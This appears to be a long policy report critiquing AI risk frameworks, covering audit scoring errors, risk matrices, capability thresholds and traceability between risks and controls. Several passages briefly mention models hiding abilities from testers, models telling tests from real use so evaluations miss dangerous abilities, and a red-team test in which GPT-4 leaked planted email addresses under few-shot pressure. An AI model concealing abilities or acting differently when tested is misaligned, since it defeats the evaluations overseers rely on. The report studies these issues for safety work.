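Unenforceable controls account for 12 of the 136 concerns, or about 9%. Under-defined processes and ambiguous specifications account for 93, or 68%, almost exactly their share in the American standards. If these proportions are roughly right, most of what auditors find wrong with such documents is missing detail, and supplying much of it would require no new research.

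The NIST framework has nearly three times as many concerns as ALTAI in the table, but that doesn't show it is worse. It may simply have more text to find fault with, and the study does not count the controls in each document. Accounting for the number of controls can change the ranking. Stevens and colleagues called CIP 007-6 the strongest of their three standards "qualitatively and quantitatively", and it did have the fewest concerns, but it is also very short. Their figures work out to about 27 concerns per 100 controls for CIP 007-6, 26 for the IRS standard and 5 for PCI DSS.

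The root causes are also less distinct than the table suggests. In the NIST framework, the auditors filed the undefined phrase "acceptable limits" under ambiguous specification. They treated the failure to define when a system "exceeds risk tolerances" as an under-defined process, and "regular tracking", with no frequency or method, as an unenforceable control. In ALTAI, they put "state-of-the-art" data protection under data vulnerability, on the ground that the checklist does not define it. All four phrases have much the same fault, which is that the reader has to supply the missing standard or interval. (The "regular tracking" in question does not seem to be the tracking of risks in Measure 3.1. It matches an item in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a privacy group's guide to NIST's suggested actions, about tracking how people and AI systems work together.)

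The high alpha scores show only that the readers agreed on which clauses had a concern. They resolved their disagreements about root causes by discussion, and the study gives no score for their agreement beforehand. Another team could find most of the same clauses but assign several of them to different root causes.

The study could therefore easily have counted 5 or 25 unenforceable controls instead of 12. Its examples, which include one about documenting the use of transparency tools and another about separating duties, are all vague rather than impossible. Under the five tests, most would fail for lack of specification, and a company could fix them by writing down who does what and how often.

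### Two controls that turned out to be enforceable

The UK toolkit advises organisations to consult their data protection officer, who advises them on privacy law, about whether they have a lawful basis for processing data. The auditors first judged this unenforceable because the toolkit gave no instructions for the consultation. After talking to the experts, they accepted that an organisation can enforce it by keeping a record of the consultation. One expert, a risk management specialist, had insisted on such records.

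An auditor can ask for the officer's written advice and check whether it predates the processing. That would show that someone asked for advice, but not that the officer understood the system or that anyone followed the advice, so the control could still do little for the people whose data the company holds. But the original objection was that nobody could enforce the control, and an auditor can do so by checking for a dated memo. The published total still counts this control as one of the toolkit's two unenforceable ones. Without it, the total for all three documents would be 11.

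The auditors similarly withdrew their finding that one ALTAI control was unenforceable, after the experts replied that machine learning specialists can carry it out without making anything less secure. ALTAI therefore has a zero in that column. The auditors also dropped nine concerns about the NIST framework, some of them about unenforceable controls, because the experts said that people who work in AI and cybersecurity could deal with these adequately.

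These reversals suggest that someone who has only the text will overestimate how many controls are unenforceable. Organisations have routine practices that don't appear in the standard, and a person who has done the job can often name the record that would prove compliance. An auditor should probably ask such a person before labelling a control unenforceable.

The method can also undercount infeasible controls. Both teams assumed perfect compliance, and therefore that an organisation can do what each control requires. That assumption is useful for finding gaps that remain after everyone has complied, but it makes the method a poor way to find controls that nobody could carry out. The team noticed the home guards requirement only because it is so obviously impractical. A promise to detect hidden behaviour in a model may sound reasonable, and a reader would need to know the experimental record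 to see that no reliable method exists. The Guelph team acknowledges that it did not account for concerns its auditors missed. The 9% is best taken as the share of faults that careful readers called unenforceable, and infeasible controls could be more common.

### Checking the scores

The Guelph study also turns its findings into numbers. For each concern, the auditors rated probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). The risk score is

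risk score = probability × severity,

so it runs from 1 to 20. The average for the NIST framework is 10.54, for the UK toolkit 10.10 and for ALTAI 9.21.

Multiplying the ratings can mislead because they are only ranks. A "frequent" problem does not happen exactly five times as often as an "unlikely" one. A catastrophic problem that seldom happens scores 8 (4 × 2), and so does a moderate problem that is likely (2 × 4). The study assigns risk levels of low, medium, high or extremely high from a separate table, where the catastrophic problem is high risk and the moderate one is medium.

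The figure that readers are most likely to remember is the "compliance-security gap percentage". Its formula is

gap = (high concerns + extremely high concerns) ÷ all concerns × 100.

The study reports gaps of 69.23% for the NIST framework, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the UK toolkit. Anyone can check these against its own counts, with one complication. The summary table of risk levels swaps the rows for NIST and ALTAI, giving ALTAI 78 concerns and NIST 28. The detailed discussion of each framework, the root causes and the later table of scores all have them the other way round, so the mistake is almost certainly in the summary table. With the rows corrected, the result is:

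| Framework | Extremely high | High | All concerns | Gap from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 19 | 30 | 78 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 0 | 17 | 28 | 61% | 75.00% |
| UK toolkit | 3 | 16 | 30 | 63% | 80.00% |

All three frameworks have nearly the same proportion of serious concerns, so the published ranking, in which the UK toolkit is clearly the worst, does not hold by this measure. Moving a single ALTAI concern from medium to high would give ALTAI the highest proportion.

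The published percentages correspond to 54, 21 and 24 serious concerns, which is 5, 4 and 5 more than the study's own counts. Problems that are likely and moderate could account for the difference, because they are a medium risk in the study's table of risk levels but a high risk under the conditions attached to its formula. The study may have used one rule for the counts and the other for the percentages. That would not explain the discussion section, which puts the NIST gap at 56.41%, or 44 concerns out of 78.

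The measure's name would be misleading even if the arithmetic were correct. According to the study's abstract, the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". But the formula divides serious concerns by all concerns, and every concern on the list is a fault that an auditor found. Nobody counted the risks that the framework does address. Measuring a real gap would have required a list of threats to AI systems, drawn up in advance, and a count of the threats that each framework fails to cover.

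If the regulator fixed all 11 medium-risk concerns in the UK toolkit and changed nothing else, the toolkit would be better, but its gap score would rise from 63% to 100% because only its 19 serious concerns would remain. A regulator could also lower the score by adding a few dozen trivial mistakes.

Two other scores have similar problems. The root cause vulnerability score is the share of a framework's total risk score that comes from one root cause. The study gives a single average for each framework: 0.25 for NIST and the UK toolkit, and 0.33 for ALTAI. It cites the higher figure as evidence that ALTAI's weaknesses are concentrated in particular areas. However, the shares always add up to 1, so their average depends only on how many root causes have concerns under them. ALTAI's average is higher because it has concerns under three root causes instead of four.

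The "attack vector potential index" is supposed to measure how exposed a framework leaves its users to attack. For each root cause, the authors multiply its share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and then add up the results. If the two shares are about equal, this amounts to squaring each share and adding. For ALTAI, that gives

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51,

which is the published value, and the same calculation reproduces the published 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the UK toolkit. Economists use this sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here it measures how unevenly the concerns fall across four labels. A framework with one trivial fault would get the maximum score of 1, while a framework with 400 catastrophic faults, spread evenly over the four root causes, would get 0.25. ALTAI's high score reflects the fact that 19 of its 28 concerns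 share a label. In the discussion section, ALTAI's index is 4.23 and its root cause score is 8.50, and neither number is possible under the study's own definitions, since neither score can exceed 1.

These problems do not undermine the 136 concerns, which anyone can look up and dispute individually, and the counts by root cause add up in the text. But the summary scores should not guide a choice between frameworks, and an auditor should not cite the gap as evidence of how much risk a framework leaves uncovered.

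People have already repeated it that way. Cyber Science Lab says on its page about *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* that NIST fails to address 69.23% of identified risks. Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Security-First AI Governance*, a workshop presentation of the same research, conclude that 60 to 80% of high-risk AI vulnerabilities "remain unaddressed". They also attribute 55 AI security breaches in 2023 to systems that complied with a framework. The full paper instead describes an increase of 55 security breaches that year, and it cites a news article whose headline mentions 55 AI incidents but not security or compliance.

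### Are these fair documents to audit for security?

The obvious defence of the three AI frameworks is that none was written as a security standard. ALTAI covers trustworthy AI in general, the UK toolkit covers data protection, and NIST's framework includes security as one topic among many. It may therefore be unfair to criticise them for failing to specify encryption.

The Guelph paper largely grants this. It says it does not suggest that the frameworks "fail at their original missions". It objects to organisations treating the documents as security guides and assuming that compliance will protect them. That is a reasonable warning, but a much narrower claim than the abstract's statement about unaddressed risks.

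Some of the study's tables and recommendations refer to the Playbook, NIST's companion to the framework, which lists suggested actions for each outcome. NIST says that these suggestions are not a checklist and that organisations may use as many or as few as they like. An organisation that skips a suggestion breaks no rule, so it is odd to call the suggestion unenforceable.

Stevens and colleagues heard the same defence in 2018, when NIST told them that compliance programmes were never meant to serve as audit checklists. MITRE, a non-profit that helps catalogue software flaws, argued that the IRS had not intended Publication 1075 to be detailed enough to direct secure programming. But a standard's gaps matter if auditors use it as a checklist, even if it was not written for that purpose. All four of the study's outside experts had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, and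 the auditors who inspected New York City Cyber Command in early 2018 had used Publication 1075 this way.

This reply applies less clearly to the AI frameworks. Auditors and companies turn the American standards into checklists largely because of the penalties, and the NIST framework has none. The Guelph study asserts that many organisations use AI frameworks as informal security guides, but it did not survey any to find out how. The reply would be stronger if lawmakers gave companies legal protection for following a framework, as Colorado did for a time, because a company in court would then want to show that it had followed each line.

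The study's real-world examples do not fill this gap. To illustrate the dangers of vague wording in the NIST framework, it cites incidents such as a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, the theft of Clearview AI's client list and a 2017 data leak at the internet company Cloudflare. All of these happened before NIST published the framework in January 2023, so they can't show that its wording contributed. They do show that unclear processes can be dangerous, but few people would dispute that. The officials in New York provided a much better kind of evidence by looking for the predicted weaknesses in a network that followed the standard. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for an AI framework.

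Madhavan and colleagues planned to extend their audit to documents such as the EU AI Act, enlarge the expert panel to 15 to 20 people, and track changes to the frameworks. As of early December 2026, no repeat of the audit appears to have been published, but the complaint behind it is still current. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, lists security standards among the field's priorities and calls for "adoptable, measurable, and technically grounded specifications" that organisations can apply consistently.

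NIST plans to update the Playbook after it finishes revising the framework. The revision would be a good time for a second audit, which could check the new text against the 78 concerns. For a fair comparison, the auditors would need to count the controls in both versions and ask a few organisations that use the framework to look for the predicted problems in their own systems.

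## Missing risk matrices and undefined risk levels

Suppose a company's safety policy requires the board to approve any high-risk release but doesn't define which risks are high. Although the rule specifies an actor, an action and a trigger, the product team can call a release "medium" risk and ship it without telling the board. An auditor who thinks the label is wrong has no definition to check it against.

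Organisations usually define risk levels with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell gives a risk level, often as a colour, and the organisation attaches an action to each level. In the oil industry, according to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, green means a risk is acceptable, yellow means staff should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means they must reduce it. Without a matrix or some other rule, staff have to choose the level themselves, often while a release depends on their decision.

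### Clauses that depend on undefined levels

Organisations using the NIST framework have to rank risks, but the framework has no rule for doing so. Under Map 5.1, an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. Under Manage 1.3, it plans responses to the risks "deemed high priority, as identified by the map function". But no clause in the Map function covers assigning a priority. Manage 1.2 comes closest. Under it, organisations prioritise by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods", but NIST does not say how to combine the three. Two teams could record identical estimates for a hiring tool that sometimes rejects qualified women and still disagree on whether the risk is high priority.

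An early NIST draft avoided this problem by asking for responses to all "enumerated risks". NIST later narrowed the clause to the "most significant" ones. UC Berkeley researchers, commenting on the second draft, recommended widening it to all "identified risks", but NIST kept a ranking. This spares organisations from writing plans for trivial risks, but requires someone to decide which risks are trivial.

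The framework's strongest instruction also leaves the risk level undefined. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risk, for example where "catastrophic risks are present". It gives no probability, because NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. Almost any powerful model has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so the instruction could stop every frontier developer or none, depending on how strictly it is read.

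The phrase "acceptable limits", which the Guelph auditors flagged as ambiguous, is a milder case. The suggestion in NIST's *Measure*, part of the Playbook, begins "Define acceptable limits for system performance", so NIST leaves the definition to the reader. A hospital that writes "the tool may miss no more than 2 tumours in 100" has followed the suggestion. If it copies "acceptable limits" into its policy without defining them, the hospital is at fault.

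Company policies often define severity better than likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues describe how OpenAI's policy covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. By OpenAI's definition, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Two assessors could mostly agree on whether an imagined attack meets that definition but disagree about whether it is plausible, because the policy gives no number for plausibility. California's SB 53 has the same imbalance. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but describes the required likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

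Microsoft's wording is looser than either. Ziosi and colleagues quote its promise to apply safeguards so that the marginal risks of a model "are appropriately addressed". (Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it.)

### A framework that supplies the levels

Hospitals have had to solve this problem. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) published a risk matrix in 2008, with guidance that a matrix should "provide consistent results" when people in different roles and professions use it. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapted the NHS criteria to study infections from blood transfusions. The table compares this version with the NIST provisions.

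| Step | NIST AI framework | NHS criteria, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the likelihood | "identified and documented" (Map 5.1) | Low: "Frequency between 0.0001 and 0.00099" |
| Rate the severity | "identified and documented" (Map 5.1) | High: "Increase in length of hospital stay by >15 days" |
| Find the risk level | "deemed high priority" (Manage 1.3) | Each combination has a colour |
| Act on it | Plan and document a response | Orange: "requires attention and a control process" |

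A nurse and an accountant can both use a patient's record to count the days spent in hospital. For a risk that has not yet hurt anyone, they will have to guess the length of the stay and may disagree, but they will be guessing the same quantity.

NIST has published such a table before, in its 2012 guide to risk assessments for computer security, Special Publication 800-30. In that guide's five-by-five matrix, a risk of moderate likelihood and high impact is rated moderate. NIST presumably left a matrix out of the AI framework because the framework's users vary too much, which is also why it left out checking intervals.

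### Cox's critique

An auditor might conclude that every framework should contain a matrix. The best-known argument against this comes from the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared the levels in a matrix with a simple numerical measure of risk:

risk = likelihood × severity.

If severity is a loss, the product of probability and severity is the expected loss. For example, a two-by-two matrix could split probability and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.5. A risk is then low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise.

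| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | Low |
| B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 | Medium |

Risk A has nearly four times the expected loss of risk B but gets the lower level. A company that used this matrix to decide where to spend its safety budget would wrongly start with risk B.

It can get worse than an occasional mistake. Frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare, partly because people work hard to prevent the severe ones. Cox modelled this with a straight line on which likelihood falls as severity rises. Suppose that every risk satisfies

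likelihood = 0.75 − severity.

A risk on the line falls in the low cell only if both values are below 0.5, so its severity must be between 0.25 and 0.5. Its expected loss is then at least 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. All the other risks on the line are medium, and each has an expected loss below 0.125, so every medium risk is smaller than every low one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because using the matrix to decide whether a low or a medium risk is larger always gives the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

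He makes three other complaints. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%, because so many different risks share a level. The levels are a poor guide to spending, since they omit what each remedy costs and how well it works. A company might spend £1 million to reduce a red risk's £10 million expected loss by 1%, saving £100,000, when the same money would have eliminated a yellow risk's £2 million expected loss. Finally, people must judge which category a risk belongs in, so two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

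Cox also asked what a matrix would need in order to be at least roughly right. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in likelihood and severity cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
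- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour as far as possible, with exceptions only for the intermediate colours.

With three colours and equal divisions, only one three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The column for the lowest severity and the row for the lowest likelihood are green, the cell for the highest severity and likelihood is red, and the other three cells are yellow. Even this matrix misorders some risks. A risk with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.30 is green, although its expected loss of 0.285 is more than double that of a yellow risk with both values at 0.35 (about 0.12).

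Every risk in the lowest likelihood category is green, however bad the outcome, which is a serious problem for AI. If the matrix divides likelihood into equal thirds, that category includes anything up to 33%, so a one-in-four chance of the worst harm on the scale would count as low risk. Most of the dangers that AI companies write safety policies about are unlikely and extremely severe, so they would fall in this category.

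### In defence of matrices

Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, accepts that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but values them because they prompt discussion and bring some consistency to how people set priorities. In a reply to Cox, Talbot argues that the criticisms hold for badly designed matrices. Talbot says that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix, and that Cox's paper lacks the tables of descriptions that help users decide what counts as "likely". These are fair points about Cox's example, but larger matrices also misorder risks, as the three-by-three case shows, and bad design seems to be common. JPT reports that most of the papers in a review of oil-industry matrices coloured their cells inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

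Scales that rise by multiples remove much of the trouble. Britain's National Risk Register puts likelihood into five categories: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Suppose that severity also rises fivefold from one category to the next, and that the designer gives all the cells on a diagonal the same level, so that one step up in severity offsets one step down in likelihood. Outside the open-ended categories at the edges, a risk can outrank a larger one only if they are on neighbouring diagonals, and the larger one is at most five times as big. A one-in-four chance of catastrophe would no longer be in the same row as a one-in-a-million chance.

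People find such scales hard to read. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. Matrices did not always convey information better than a short paragraph of text with the same content. Participants understood matrices better when the labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, probably because the larger numbers made the unequal steps obvious.

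Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on Canadian data for 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about, but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. It misordered risks only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. The matrix rated one of these, with a calculated risk of 0.21, as medium, and the real TT virus, with a risk of 3, as low.

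The colours seem to have caused that error. On the researchers' own scales, which rise roughly tenfold at each step, TT virus is one diagonal above the invented infection, so a matrix coloured by diagonals could not have ranked it lower. The calculated risks are not obviously a better guide, though, because they depend on guesses about how bad each disease is. By that measure TT virus, which is not known to make people ill, is 30 times as great a risk as HIV, which scores 0.1. Few patients would accept that ranking, which arises because the researchers judged HIV to be 10,000 times as severe but TT virus was 300,000 times as common in donors.

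Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep their matrices and use them to inform decisions, but should not let a risk's colour on the matrix determine the decision. This is sensible advice for a hospital manager, but it is harder to follow in an AI safety policy, where a rule such as "high risks go to the board" is meant to make the risk level trigger the action.

### Numerical tolerances and capability thresholds

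*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales (2021)* argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessments, in which analysts give a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity. An organisation can then state its risk tolerance as a number. In aviation, failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

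With a numerical limit like this, nobody has to interpret the word "high". Engineers estimate how often each part fails, work out which combinations of failures would bring down the aircraft, and compare the total probability with the limit. Two engineers with the same data should get similar answers. An AI developer could write a similar rule, such as "we will not release a model that adds more than one chance in 100,000 per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people". The rule would be clear, but today nobody could say with confidence whether a given model complied with it.

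Most AI companies use capability thresholds instead. These are based on what a model can do, which companies can test before release, and leave out how likely anyone is to do harm with it.

Likelihood still matters. If one model is available only to 50 vetted laboratories and an equally capable one is free for anyone to download and modify, both cross the same threshold, but the second is much more likely to reach someone who wants to cause an epidemic. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether equal levels in different fields represent equal risk, for example whether a company's fourth level for biological weapons is as dangerous as its fourth level for automated AI research. A board that wanted to spend its safety budget on the greater danger could not identify it from the level numbers.

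A threshold also needs a rule for unclear test results. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those companies treated uncertainty as if the model had reached the threshold. Under a policy that applies only "if the model reaches the threshold", another company could treat the same uncertainty as a pass. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. This is likely to make unclear results more common.

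### Risk tiers in the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer than the NIST framework to requiring a decision rule. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Commitment 4, signatories agree to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to using those criteria to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using a model.

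Measure 4.1 requires the company to define tiers for each systemic risk in terms of the model's capabilities. The company may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain and justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It can use a different kind of criterion where tiers are unsuitable, except for the four risks that the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

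The company still chooses how much risk to accept. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defining the tiers in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. That may be too optimistic, because the code allows a company to update its framework if it records what it changed and why. A company could loosen a tier shortly before releasing a model, but the regulator would have a dated explanation, which is much more than anyone could get from a company that had never defined "high".

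The code also leaves some levels open, including the size of the safety margin, which only has to be appropriate. Two companies could therefore find similar abilities in similar models and reach opposite decisions while both followed the code. But two assessors within one company should be able to reach the same decision if the company has written its tiers well. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, with powers that include requesting information and recalling models.

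### Estimating the odds of something that has never happened

A clean record says surprisingly little about rare disasters. If disasters happen independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the probability of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). Setting this to 5% gives

*r* ≈ 3/*n*,

which is roughly the highest rate that a clean record of *n* years leaves believable. Suppose that in four years of widespread use nobody has started an epidemic with a chatbot's help. The record is still compatible with a rate of 0.75 a year, or three epidemics every four years. Nobody thinks the rate is that high, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from somewhere other than the record.

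Aviation has the same problem, since no manufacturer can fly a new aircraft for three billion hours before selling it. Engineers get around this by testing components whose failure rates they can measure, and by checking their estimates against decades of accident reports. AI developers have less evidence to draw on because models change every few months, so last year's record may not apply to this year's model. Unlike mechanical wear, attackers also adapt to safeguards and look for weak points.

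Researchers have tried to estimate the risk anyway. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is in a given year. The median expert estimated 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4%.

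These figures are useful to a regulator even if each is wrong by a factor of three, because they suggest that the two safeguards together would remove most of the added risk. However, most of the experts in the study did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, and tests found that one had already done so by the time the study appeared. Since they misjudged when the capability would arrive, they may also have misjudged what would follow.

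SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, took a more mechanical approach to cyberattack risk in December 2025. Its researchers built nine models of different kinds of attack and broke each into steps. They estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models acting as experts made these estimates based on an AI system's scores on hacking benchmarks. The researchers then ran simulations to carry the uncertainty in the estimates through to the final figure.

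The main achievement is that a critic can now dispute one assumption at a time. But the four estimates are multiplied together, so if each could be off by a factor of two, the total could be off by a factor of 16. The inputs are also mostly judgement, so a company that compared the output with a strict numerical limit would be relying on more precision than the method has.

Asking assessors about things they can observe can also reduce disagreement. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) notes that someone who has to say whether a system poses "high fairness risks" must first decide what "high" means. It proposes 64 factors that an organisation can document. For example, assessors check whether anyone has tested for bias and how often such incidents have happened before, rather than guessing the likelihood of a biased decision. However, the factors are added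 up into a score, and in any such score several good answers can hide one alarming one, so some findings may need to trigger action by themselves.

An auditor therefore shouldn't fail a framework just because it has no matrix. The framework must, however, have a decision rule that two competent assessors, working separately from the same evidence, would apply in the same way. The company whose board approves high-risk releases could write: "A release is high risk if specialist testers get usable help with a biological weapon in 2 or more of 200 attempts, or if the safeguards team cannot complete the test." This rule needs no matrix and no estimate of how many people want to build such a weapon. The company would still have to justify the figure of 2 in 200, because assessors can apply a rule consistently even if it is far too lax.

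## Safeguards that are not matched to risks

A company that rates a risk as high still needs a safeguard that reduces it. Some frameworks contain uncovered risks, which are risks named without any safeguard against them. For example, a company might warn that its model could hide abilities from testers, then never mention the subject again. The opposite fault is an unmapped mitigation, a safeguard not tied to any named risk, such as "staff receive annual training in responsible AI".

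A long list of measures can hide both faults. Suppose a policy names 12 risks and, twenty pages later, lists 60 safeguards. Many readers will assume the safeguards cover the risks, since there are five for each. But 40 of them might concern data privacy, and none might concern theft of the model. Broad headings make the gaps harder to notice. Twenty measures under "security" look thorough even if they all protect the company's own servers and none stops a customer from using the model to attack other people's servers.

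### A worked traceability table

Engineers use traceability tables to look for such gaps. In the example below, for an imaginary developer, each row is a risk, each column is a control, and a tick means the control should reduce the risk.

| Risk | C1: output filter | C2: customer identity checks | C3: encrypted weights | C4: staff training | C5: published principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: a novice uses the model to make a pathogen | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
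| R2: a thief copies the model | | | ✓ | | |
| R3: the model hides abilities from testers | | | | | |
| R4: a criminal uses the model to write malware | ✓ | | | | |

The row for R3 is empty, so one of the four risks has no control. The columns for C4 and C5 are empty, so two of the five controls are not matched to any risk. Rows with a single tick also deserve attention because those risks depend on one control. If the output filter fails, the identity checks still give some protection against R1, but R4 has no protection. R2 likewise has no protection if encryption fails.

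The company could raise its coverage from 75% to 100% by deleting R3 from the list, without making anyone safer. An auditor should therefore compare the company's list of risks with one the company did not write, such as the four risks the EU code specifies.

A control that isn't matched to any listed risk may still be useful. Staff training, for example, might help with every risk if it makes engineers more willing to report problems. The auditor can ask what would go wrong if the company dropped the control. A good answer identifies a listed risk that the control addresses, or sometimes a risk the company forgot to list. If nobody has an answer, the company should stop presenting the control as a safeguard.

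### What a tick is worth

A tick records somebody's opinion that a control helps, but not how much it helps or against whom. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, by an auditing firm, follows the risk that a model will reveal personal information, which seven outside frameworks cover. It uses published test results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. Testers put email addresses into the text the model was working with and counted how often it disclosed them. The rate was 0% when they simply asked, 51% after they showed the model one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three examples.

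A company that ran only the first test could honestly tick the cell where "trained to refuse" meets "leaks personal data", and the tick would look the same if the result were 84%. Averaging the three results gives 45%, which hides both how well the model did with a casual user and how badly it did under light pressure, so Eticas grades a system on its worst result. The model is old and Eticas sells audits, but a tick would still not show how well a safeguard works.

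Eticas also leaves a visible blank for each known way the harm could happen that it has no test for, such as one customer's data appearing in another customer's answers. A traceability table could also show these gaps if each cell held either the test, its date and its result, or the word "untested".

Two ticks in a row can mislead in another way. Suppose that the output filter misses 10% of attempts to get help with a pathogen and the identity checks miss 20%. If the two fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past both is

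0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%.

But a person who can forge an identity may also be good at rewording questions to fool a filter. If every attempt that beats the filter also beats the identity checks, the share that gets past both is 10%, and the identity checks add nothing. An auditor has to test both controls together to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

### Maps of the whole field

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025), by a team based mainly at MIT, collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. It sorts 815 of them into four categories: operational processes (295), governance and oversight (248), transparency and accountability (171), and technical or security measures (101). The other 16, including "avoiding hype", did not fit any category.

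Many of the mitigations do not specify a risk, according to Saeri and colleagues, who call mapping them to risks a critical next step. They did record whether each document links its measures to risks. Adding up their figures gives:

| Link between measures and risks | Documents | Mitigations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 7 | 539 |
| Implicit, through risks mentioned in the descriptions | 2 | 221 |
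| None | 4 | 71 |
| Total | 13 | 831 |

Only about 9% of the mitigations (71) come from documents that link none of their mitigations to risks. The number of unmapped mitigations could be much higher, because each document is labeled as a whole and can link some of its mitigations to risks but not others. The low percentage therefore may not contradict the complaint that safeguards are not matched to risks.

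The collection is more useful as a stock of ideas than as a guide to gaps, because it groups mitigations by type of activity rather than by risk. A company worried about theft of its model cannot look up "theft" and see what the 13 documents recommend. Testing and auditing accounts for 127 mitigations and risk management for another 125, so nearly a third of the list consists largely of ways to find and organise problems that someone must then fix. Only 9 concern model alignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that these counts do not show how important a mitigation is or how many organisations have adopted it.

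They also chose well-known documents in English instead of searching systematically, and did not assess whether any mitigation works. Two of their sources are a draft of the EU code, since replaced by the final text, and SB 1047, a California bill that never became law. The December 2025 edition has the same 831 entries as the first edition from July 2025. In August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still called the taxonomy preliminary.

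The first edition, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), shows why a traceability table built by a language model needs human checking. The 2025 AI assistants that the researchers tried missed some mitigations, merged others and occasionally invented one, so people had to check the entries against the original documents.

Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, started from the risks instead. All three worked at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They wrote 50 risk scenarios, drafted over 100 controls with at least one for each scenario, and merged the overlapping ones until 41 remained. On average, each control addresses 4.1 scenarios, and each scenario has between three and four controls. Red teaming, in which people test a system by trying to break it, addresses the most scenarios, with eight.

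They then compared their 41 controls with Colorado's original AI Act. None matched its requirement that companies disclose any algorithmic discrimination they discover, a gap that someone could easily miss when reading a list of sensible controls. They added a 42nd control, for responding to incidents.

The links themselves are weaker evidence. Eisenberg and colleagues assume that each control has a non-negligible effect on the risks it is linked to, but say they have not measured any effect. Some effects are clear without measurement. For example, the framework links poor transparency about training data to a control on documentation, and a company that records where its data came from has clearly done something about missing records. The framework also links the control "implement AI alignment validation system" to the risk that an AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones, but this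 control helps only if somebody can build a system that reliably validates alignment. The average of 4.1 counts both links equally.

The team did most of the checking by interviewing seven colleagues, and also used Anthropic's Claude to look for gaps. Only part of the mapping is public, so outsiders can dispute only some of the links.

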